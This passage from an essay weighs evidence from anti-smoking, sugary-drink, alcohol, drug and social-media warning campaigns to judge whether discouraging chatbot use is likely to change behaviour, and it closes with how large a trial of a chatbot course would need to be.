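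Higher prices and legal restrictions caused much of the rest of the decline in smoking. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes reduces consumption in rich countries by about 4%. Governments also restricted advertising and banned smoking in offices, restaurants and aeroplanes. No one can say exactly how much of the decline came from persuasion alone, because the campaigns, taxes and bans overlapped, and the campaigns helped win support for the laws.

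Campaigns against chatbots have almost none of the rules and costs that backed campaigns against smoking. Many chatbots are free, and companies promote them heavily. Smokers who quit also gave up something that did them little good, whereas someone who gives up chatbots may lose real help. The history of smoking therefore supports organised discouragement of that kind much more than it supports a friend's disapproval.

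Warning labels on sugary drinks are a better test of persuasion alone, since they change neither the price nor the law. *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters* found that warning posters in Guatemalan school shops were associated with fewer purchases of such drinks. It also describes an online experiment with 2,202 American adolescents, in which 77% of those who saw no health warning chose a sugary drink, compared with 61% to 65% of those who saw one. That choice was hypothetical, though. Pupils can also easily drink water instead, while a student with an essay due doesn't always have an easy substitute for a chatbot.

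Warnings may mostly persuade the people who need them least. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels* describes surveys of American students after the government required warnings on bottles in 1989. More students knew about the risks, but those who drank less were more likely to believe the label. The evidence on mass campaigns against drugs is even less clear. In *Media campaigns for the prevention of illicit drug use in young people*, Ferri, Allara and colleagues (2013) reviewed 23 studies of 188,934 young people and found it very difficult to reach any conclusion, partly because the studies measured different things.

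Social media is more like chatbots than alcohol or tobacco is. HealthDay (2026) reports an experiment by Anna Grummon of Stanford University and colleagues, who showed 15 messages to 1,012 people aged 13 to 29. Thirteen warned of harms such as depression or poor body image, one suggested a break from the screen, and one was neutral. Participants thought all the warnings would be more effective than the neutral message. They also rated every health warning above the suggested break, except the one about addiction, which they rated about the same as the break.

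The experiment measured how effective the warnings seemed and how much they raised awareness, but not whether anyone used social media less. People can be poor judges of what will change their behavior. The students who felt guilty about ChatGPT's water use, for example, kept using it. Grummon says that well-designed labels on tobacco and alcohol change behavior on average, but that researchers still need to find out what pop-up warnings do.

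### What carries over to chatbots

The analogy gives good reason to doubt that asking people to give up chatbots entirely will succeed if they already find them useful. It gives much less reason to doubt that narrower requests will succeed, particularly where a school or employer can supervise the work. It also doesn't show that refusers are ignorant or put anyone else at risk, because most of them don't hide information as abstinence-only programmes did.

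The precedents favor lessons that teach people what to do over lessons that explain how the technology works. Drug education is the only field above that separates factual lessons from other kinds, and there a large gain in knowledge came with no detectable change in behavior. This evidence comes from one small study in one field, and chatbots may differ, since knowing how a model works sometimes helps a person guess when it will fail. But those who expect an explanation of tokens to change behavior by itself now need to provide evidence that it does.

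The precedents also suggest that a trial of a chatbot course should be designed to detect a small effect. If the course changed conduct as much as financial education does, it would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A trial would need more than 4,000 people, about half of them in the course, to detect an effect of that size reliably, and the Estonian experiment had 36.
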